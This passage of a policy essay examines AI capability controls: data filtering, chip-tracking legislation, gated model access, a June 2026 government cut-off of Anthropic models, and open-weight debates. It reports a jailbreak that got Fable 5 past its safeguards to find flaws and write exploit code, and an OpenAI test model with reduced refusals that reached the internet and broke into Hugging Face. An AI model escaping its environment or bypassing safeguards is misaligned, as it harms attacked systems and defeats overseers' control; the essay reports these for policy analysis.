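Tiered models complicate this picture because their additional ability was hard to recover even though it is in the published file. The ability is still only hidden, so a better attack could suddenly expose it, whereas no attack could restore knowledge that had been deleted from the file. Knowledge can also be only partly absent, as the two thirds that remained in Anthropic's filtered model show.

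### A weapon without a vital part

A password in the prompt is like a combination lock on a complete bomb, and the key to a tiered model is like the code for a lock deeper inside the bomb. A model without its virology module is more like a weapon stored apart from its nuclear components, as the Pentagon had promised before the 1960 alert. Defeating the lock would not help a thief who took such a weapon, because the missing part is somewhere else.

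Information filtered out of a model's training data is often easier to replace than plutonium removed from a weapon. Plutonium is scarce and hard to make, but much of what a filter removes is in published journals, and anyone who collects enough of it can train a substitute. Filtering therefore protects best when the information it removes is hard to find.

A developer could supply the missing module to a licensed laboratory, but the laboratory could then copy it for anyone who had the public weights. Each module in the 800-million-weight model had 49.2 million weights, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. A file that size fits on a phone and is much easier to carry off than the detached warheads that worried Agnew. Encrypting the module so that it runs only on approved hardware would help, but it would bring back the problem of who holds the key.

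Separation reduces readiness less for an AI developer than it did for the military, because a computer can load a module in a moment. A filtered model has no module to load, but for hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the withheld material. This would restore some of the lost capability for users such as approved biologists.

### Larger models, and models that can find out

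The largest model any of these groups locked had about eight billion weights, less than a hundredth of the number in the largest commercial models. Encouragingly, filtering became more effective in larger models, and less unlabelled material leaked past selective gradient masking. But Shilov and colleagues cite research in which a roughly constant number of bad documents was enough to influence a model of any size, so a filter may have to become more accurate as the training data grows. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at two and five billion weights, and GRAM's virology score at the largest size was inconsistent with the rest. The team also does not know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would weaken the separation.

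OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test on a much larger model. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber attacks, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk threshold. The test was a sensible precaution, but it is weak evidence that any lock works. The model may not have been good enough to reach the threshold, and existing open models came close to the trained copy on most of the tests.

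Filtering also does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of a chosen subject, made them worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood both supplied information and further training. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for the passage does not need the model. That is true of a single fact, but less convincing for a novice who has found forty papers and needs help combining them.

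A model may also learn about a subject that its developers left out of the training data. *ViroBench* (2026) compared models trained on genetic sequences and found that AIDO.DNA-7B, which was trained on no viral sequences, was highly competitive at classifying viruses. The paper attributes this to the remnants of old viruses in the DNA of animals and other hosts, which taught the model about viruses indirectly. Models trained on many viral sequences generally did better, however, and classifying a virus is far from designing one.

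Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established which training material leads to which abilities. Computer security is probably the hardest case, because finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing good programs, and a filter that removed every paper on hacking would leave that skill in place. The models in *Deep Ignorance* answered single questions and were not trained as assistants, so the experiments could not show what a more capable model would work out given tools and several days. A developer can test what a model knows on the day of release, but cannot control what tools or how much time people give it once the weights are public.

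## Observation: the dispute over mandatory chip tracking

Most of the locks that engineers have proposed for AI chips exist only as designs. The Chip Security Act, the American chip-control measure closest to becoming law, would require a reliable way to tell whether an exported AI chip had been smuggled to China or another country under an American arms embargo, but it would not require a lock. Chip makers, members of Congress and the Chinese government have argued about the measure for nineteen months.

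### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. The bill would have required, within 180 days of enactment, that every advanced AI chip have a mechanism for location verification before anyone exported it or moved it within a foreign country. Licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The Commerce Department was to study further measures, including ways to check what a chip was computing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could have meant locking them.

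Later drafts were looser. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted audits and company certifications as alternatives to location checks. An August draft for that year's defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2025) doubled the deadline to one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares that version with the original. Rehman is a blogger who says she has no legal experience, but she quotes the wording she criticises. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a further revision, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to add to the House's annual defence bill.

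| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification on each exported chip | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has been illegally diverted | The same, as far as it fits recommendations that Commerce first sends to Congress |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Optional for Commerce |
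| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

Under the June text, any of these could satisfy the basic requirement:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another body Commerce considers reliable that every chip is accounted for;
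- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The company's statement, which the bill calls an "attestation", is unrelated to the signed statement that a chip produces about its own software. Commerce decides which options count and may set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept a stock count from a large American cloud company in Germany but require location checks for a new firm in Malaysia.

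If the bill became law in December 2026 with the June deadlines, Commerce would owe Congress its recommendations by July 2027 and proposed regulations by September. The requirement would start by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, were inconsistent with national security, and left other export powers unable to deal with competition from untracked foreign chips.

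The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, costing $12 million through 2031. That estimate leaves out most of what exporters would spend on tracking, because the office does not count conditions on an export licence as a mandate.

### A chip that fails the check still works

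With the options listed above, an exporter or the government can learn that a chip is missing, but someone then has to find it, and nothing stops a smuggled chip from running. In nuclear weapons terms, this is custody, not use control. Two of the options do not involve the chip's electronics.

The June text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area) or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. But the clause does not ban such requirements. The text leaves Commerce's other powers untouched, and its later studies are to cover any method Commerce considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". The clause would therefore only partly reassure a foreign buyer worried about a future off-switch.

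Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has said that chips sent abroad "should be tagged" to show which country they end up in. But Commerce could comply with the June text by accepting a yearly inventory instead of tags. A senator who votes for the bill expecting tagged chips could therefore be mistaken, as Robert McNamara was about the Minuteman locks.

Inventories can also be fooled. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, describes a case in which defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because an operator who knows the date can prepare for it. She is right, and the bill's word "periodic" allows surprise visits but does not require them. A location check would work better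 against a dummy server, which has no chip to sign the reply.

### Into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the country needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

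By July, lawmakers were moving to put the bill and two other measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection.

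The measures became more likely to pass in November, for a reason that had little to do with the technology. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quotes lawmakers and advocates as saying that news of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent had improved the measures' chances. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed and that the full text might appear within days. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, because both chambers still had to vote and the president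 had to sign. Negotiators may also have changed the June wording.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China in the previous year, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Such a wide range is an argument for tracking. Criminal cases provide firmer details, but they cover fewer chips. The Washington Examiner mentions a March 2026 case in which two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, so the 600 items were probably servers containing several chips each.

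These are allegations, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December Huang conceded the main point, that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, even though he had a strong commercial reason to deny it. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether companies rerouted chips unlawfully and that Commerce has restricted seven Asian firms.

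A Chinese company can also use American chips without smuggling them, by renting time on them in another country's data centre. Tracking does not prevent this, because a location check would find the chips at their declared location.

Commerce covered rentals in a separate rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after its announcement. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an overseas data centre now needs an American licence if it supplies Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 points on the usual export-control scale, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which is too few to train a leading model quickly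 but plenty to run one. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies must also get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion.

The licence here is a legal document, unlike the signed file in an offline licensing scheme. Enforcing the rule depends on knowing who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, which a chip cannot detect. Nvidia therefore reportedly wants customer lists from neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, before it allocates chips to them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia has also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Nvidia has urged Congress to give the rental rule a statutory basis, which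 suggests that the rule is open to legal challenge.

### Backdoors, Beijing and the Clipper chip

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that the chip had one.

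Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made the company's case in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could find and use, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those. He cited the Clipper chip as a historical example.

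The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt telephone calls strongly while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy in two halves, one with the standards agency NIST and the other with the Treasury, so that neither could use it alone. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Even before this, few people outside government wanted a telephone whose keys the government held, and those who wanted privacy could get encryption software that gave the government no keys. The scheme had effectively ended by 1996.

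Splitting the key was sensible key management, but it did not reassure buyers because the American government held both halves. Foreign buyers had even less reason than Americans to trust that arrangement. They would have the same concern about a chip that stops working unless Washington approves. A hospital in Brazil or a ministry in Indonesia would have to consider whether its chips would keep working during a trade dispute with the United States.

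However, Clipper is a weaker argument against the Chip Security Act than it seems. A location check reveals a chip's approximate location, but no conversations or data. The June text does not call for the kill switch that Reber attacked. Clipper was also voluntary and had cheap substitutes, whereas a company that wants the best AI chips has few suppliers to choose from. That could change, so the bill requires Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year.

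Reber's argument is stronger as a prediction. A firmware update could add Petrie's design for offline licensing to chips already sold, so a buyer cannot easily tell a chip that only reports its position from one that might later accept an order to stop. The 2025 bill included a request for a study of modifying illicitly acquired chips, which gave grounds for expecting tracking to lead to switches.

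It is hard to establish whether fear of American control has driven away Nvidia's Chinese customers. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling its licensed H200 there, though less advanced products still brought in $2.4 billion last quarter. But American export limits and Beijing's wish to build up Chinese chip makers would have reduced sales anyway. The Chinese government also has its own reason to object to tracking, since it is the main intended target.

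### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review that November. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment or confirmation.

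Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation would be weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's later conduct supports it. Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it expanded its compliance programme and said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. The company describes Fleet Intelligence as a secure way to verify the location and identity of customers' products for American export audits, and says it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

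According to Martin, Nvidia said in May that the tool had three functions: mapping a customer's chips around the world, monitoring their health, and checking their integrity with cryptography. None of these would disable a chip. The tool is free, and its software is open source.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no starting date for the new requirement, no list of chips and no penalty for refusing, and that nobody outside the company has checked its figures. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so it leaves out the H100s that customers bought in large numbers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of timing-based location checks at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from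 Shanghai but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. A well-resourced adversary might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

The association was partly right, since nobody has tested chip tracking on a large scale against determined smugglers. Calling mandatory tracking "infeasible" is much harder to defend, particularly when an exporter might satisfy the bill with a stock count.

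Reber objected to controls that the owner does not choose. Fleet Intelligence met his standard while it was optional, but a neocloud in Singapore must now accept it to buy chips, so the owner's consent means less than it did. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already reported in early November that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

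### The objections of 1962

General Lemnitzer complained that a hurried weapon lock might fail the people who depended on it, and critics of mandatory chip tracking now make nearly the same objection when they call it "untested". He was partly right about weapon locks, since the early ones were weak and took far longer to install than planned. No lock is publicly known to have disarmed American forces as he feared, but they have never had to fight a nuclear war with one.

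Officers also resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, made a similar complaint to Martin about the November rules, which he worried could end up "vilifying an entire region". His customers in Malaysia who passed background checks now face further compliance requirements. Chet Holifield made much the same objection in 1962, when he argued that locks on weapons in secure American hands would cause delay for no benefit. Rudometkin's point is fair for honest customers, but it has the same weakness as Holifield's, because the people who vouch for a customer may be wrong.

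The military services accepted locks on nuclear weapons once they saw that locks would let them disperse the weapons. Rudometkin seems to be accepting chip tracking more quickly. If promising to install Fleet Intelligence helps his customers get chips, he told Martin, "by all means, we're going to do it". The bill encourages this bargain by asking the Commerce Department to recommend easier export terms for chips with security mechanisms. Easier exports, like dispersed warheads, would be safe only if the controls worked well.

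The commercial objection did not arise with nuclear weapon codes. Military officers could not buy bombs from another supplier, and the Joint Chiefs could complain about a presidential order but had to carry it out. Nvidia can lobby, and its foreign customers can wait for a Chinese chip. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his earlier chip bill. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks attributed to him. Buyers did reject the Clipper chip, but it was worse than its rivals, and American AI chips so far are not worse than theirs.

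In 1962 Lemnitzer feared that a unit would be unable to fire because its code had not arrived. That objection hardly applies to chip tracking yet, because a chip that is only tracked does not need a code. Foster says he will introduce a bill in the new year that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to pass a check before it could connect. If Congress takes up that proposal, the industry will be able to use Lemnitzer's best argument as well as his weaker one, because a data centre could lose the use of its chips if a licence failed to arrive.

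## Observation: gated services, a government cut-off and open weights

The lock that companies use most today is gated access, in which the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. In June 2026, an order from the US government led one company to shut every customer out of its two newest models.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model at the same price. Any paying customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but only customers Anthropic has approved can use Mythos.

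Small AI systems called classifiers check each conversation with Fable, and if they flag a request, a weaker model answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the weaker models as Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology in most applications. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Unlike a capability lock inside a model, these safeguards are in the software around the weights and leave the dangerous ability in the weights themselves. Anthropic can tighten them in a day, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

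Customers who want fewer restrictions on security work apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Main evidence | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, or business registration; a description of the work | No default limit |
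| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | Also a record of security work, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Also proof of authority to test such systems | Up to 25 |

Anthropic decides who gets access, and for the top tier it reviews each application with the US government. It aims to answer Defense applicants within two days. It can "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation in one of the two higher tiers exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all of its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit.

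This evidence shows who an applicant is and whether they do security work, but not what they intend to do. Anthropic also takes organisations' word that they run background checks and protect their accounts. Monitoring therefore has to catch dishonest customers who were approved, much as the two-person rule was meant to catch a disloyal officer.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI launched in November, needs a further approval on top of Red. Even approved users get the ordinary refusals until an administrator turns Daybreak on and the user then does the same. OpenAI can also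 end access by retiring a model, and it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027.

These gates withhold a great deal from ordinary customers. In an internal OpenAI test reported by Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*, the restricted-access model completed 95 per cent of advanced cybersecurity requests and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent. The comparison gives little indication of how well the standard model would resist someone trying to trick it.

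A developer can also widen access quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic was providing Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations and considered it too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Less than three months after that restricted release, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards.

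### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described them, like their successors, as one model with two sets of safeguards, and reported that Fable's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers, on a voluntary basis, to show the government their most capable models before release.

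At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such letters privately notify a company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. This one required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running. The order did not require the company to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

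The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify several software flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's complaint that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had taken the matter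 to the White House.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that recalling a product over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every company. On 30 June, it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But all eight of the other models it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

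That comparison is the best evidence on either side, although it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. If a small, older model can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that help from anyone. The government may have feared that worse bypasses would follow, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass. But that risk is a reason for caution about the whole class of models, and it applied equally when the government let Fable 5 return.

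The US government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June a further letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the requirement for both models. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

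In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### Who held the switch

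The June cut-off shows that a hosted model can be switched off around the world within hours, which nobody could do with published weights. The switch was also crude, because an order about foreigners shut out Americans too, including the approved defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software. A narrower cut-off might be possible now for individuals in the verification programme, since some of them will have shown Anthropic a passport. But a driving licence usually doesn't show nationality, and registering a business doesn't establish the nationality of its employees.

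Anthropic operated the switch, but the Commerce Secretary decided when to use it. Kessler testified that no other department had to approve the letter, because such notices, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. A single official could therefore start the process, whereas handling a warhead requires two people. Weaker checks are defensible because stopping a service is much less dangerous than detonating a bomb, but hospitals and power companies may come to depend on these services.

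The legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a reply to a prompt as a release of the model. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Anthropic had complied the evening it received the letter, so the order took effect long before a court could examine it.

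The government kept some informal influence after the formal controls ended. When Commerce dropped the licence requirement, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other American and foreign partners could have Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, another developer had released new models to a small group first at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

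Pakistani officials feared that American warhead locks would contain a hidden switch that let Washington disable their weapons. The June cut-off confirmed a similar fear for customers abroad. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that allied users learned they could lose a leading model overnight if Washington wished. This required no hidden switch, because the model ran on someone else's computers.

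### What a gate does not reach

A gate for customers does not restrict the developer. The OpenAI model that reached the internet from a research environment in summer 2026 then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the model's cybersecurity refusals for a test. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem, while the defenders were using commercial models that refused some of the help they needed. That week two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A switch that only cuts off customers would not have helped here, because no customer was involved.

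A gate has no effect on published weights either, and Commerce's letter to Anthropic could not affect foreign models. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the findings in Amazon's report.

Leaked weights are just as hard to withdraw. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral AI's early-access customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model, the company's chief executive confirmed. The Mistral leak, and probably the Meta one, came from someone the developer had allowed to have the file. Hosting a model prevents this kind of leak because the customer never receives the weights.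 There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a leading company's weights, but a competent spy would try to hide the theft.

Finally, a competitor can imitate a model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have done this with its models. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $40,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The imitator still needs a capable model of its own to start from, and it is uncertain how close a copy $40,000 would buy.

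The gate gives some protection against imitation. If a classifier sends dangerous questions to a weaker model, the imitator collects the weaker model's answers on those subjects. But the imitator can still copy the stronger model's programming skill, and much the same skill is needed to find flaws in programs. The law gives limited protection too, because the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest claim in most cases, and terms of service do not bind people who never agreed to them.

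Developers have begun to use gated services to restrict distillation and related uses. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would continue to downgrade some requests, partly because its terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. The company also said it wanted to keep Claude from being used to optimise chips made by America's adversaries. Gating can therefore protect a company's market or a country's lead in chips, as well as keep attack code from criminals.

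### How long a lead lasts

A lock on an ability loses most of its value once a public model has the same ability. How soon that happens depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. The Singapore Consensus put the gap at several months in 2026. In June, RUSI thought the gap had narrowed sharply and that some open models were close to the frontier on cybersecurity tests, though closed models were still better at the hardest work of exploiting flaws. It also cautioned that the widely cited figure of some months is poorly proven.

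The Kimi result is weak evidence on this question. It shows that a Chinese model could match Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, but one of those tasks, writing the attack demonstration, was easy enough for Haiku 4.5. The leading models also keep improving. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent and Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored 76.3 per cent. An open model that caught up with an earlier Mythos would still be well behind the newest one.

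Attackers, however, need only a model good enough for the job, not the newest one. Further progress at the frontier does not delay the date when an open model becomes good enough. If open models trail closed ones by six months, a gate around a given ability protects for about six months after the first closed model acquires it, however well the gate works.

The value of those months depends on how defenders use them. Suppose a restricted model helps them repair half of the remaining serious flaws in important software every three months. A three-month lead would then leave half of the flaws for attackers with an equally good open model, a six-month lead would leave a quarter, and a twelve-month lead would leave a sixteenth. Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, relies on this reasoning. A lead is less useful in biology, because protection can't be sent out like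 a software update, and developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer than the lead lasts.

The gap also limits what locks that take years to deploy can achieve. Chips with the strongest proposed controls would not make up most of frontier computing until 2030 at the earliest. By then, public models will probably have the abilities that companies restrict today, unless governments stop developers from publishing such models or developers find a way to leave those abilities out.

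### The dispute over publishing weights

Anthropic wants such limits for the most dangerous models. In July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position, which Mishcon de Reya summarises. He proposed tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers, but he did not ask for a ban on open weights.

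The best argument for this position is that publication is permanent. If the government was wrong to close Fable 5, the error lasted 18 days, but nobody can undo the publication of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Mishcon de Reya accepts this argument for models that consistently outperform human experts at attacking computers, but thinks it is much weaker for less capable ones. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 was better at this than all but the most skilled experts, so the best closed models are near that threshold or past it.

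Critics say that large companies can afford compulsory tests more easily than small open-source teams, and would gain from losing free competitors. That is true, and a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the threshold, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. A more serious, practical problem is that an American law would leave Chinese developers free to publish their models. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese family of models, is the most downloaded on Hugging Face. The law would therefore extend the useful life of a lock only if China adopted similar rules or fell further behind.

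Others think that keeping weights secret is futile. The security engineer Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, compares it with failed attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and the copying of music and films. AT&T gave universities the Unix code under severe legal restrictions, which the universities largely ignored. Then Linux, a free replacement, made the secret commercially worthless. Muffett concludes that a country or company will keep its lead by publishing widely and innovating quickly.

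The comparison is right about leaks, and LLaMA and Mistral fit it well. But by Muffett's dates, the Unix restrictions lasted from about 1975 to about 1995. A control that failed to protect AT&T's business might still be a great success if it kept the ability to make weapons out of general circulation for even five years. Volunteers could also write Linux on ordinary computers, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips. Leicht's *Locked Down* makes a similar point about cryptography, which escaped control because, unlike AI, it did not depend on expensive central infrastructure. Muffett's history is therefore a good reason to expect secrecy to fail eventually, but a poor guide to how soon that will happen.

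Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries more that the controls will succeed and leave too much power in a few hands. He expects governments to tighten control gradually, through reasonable-looking responses to particular scares. Much of his evidence comes from June. Companies now consult the administration before a release because they fear another order like the one against Fable 5. The executive order also lets officials set a classified threshold for which models they want to see first. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to a model under a published law.

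This fear is well founded, since the government used its power over Fable 5 with no public standard for when it would do so. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it. That power had some limits in practice, though. Customers and allies complained loudly, one customer sued, and the administration backed down within three weeks.

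Open weights offer some protection against another cut-off. A firm that lost Fable 5 on 12 June could keep working if it had an open model on its own machines. Mishcon de Reya adds that some professional work needs such a model anyway, because confidential evidence cannot leave the building or because commercial services refuse authorised security tests. Anthropic's Red Team tier has since partly addressed the refusals, but it does not help with data that must stay on the premises.

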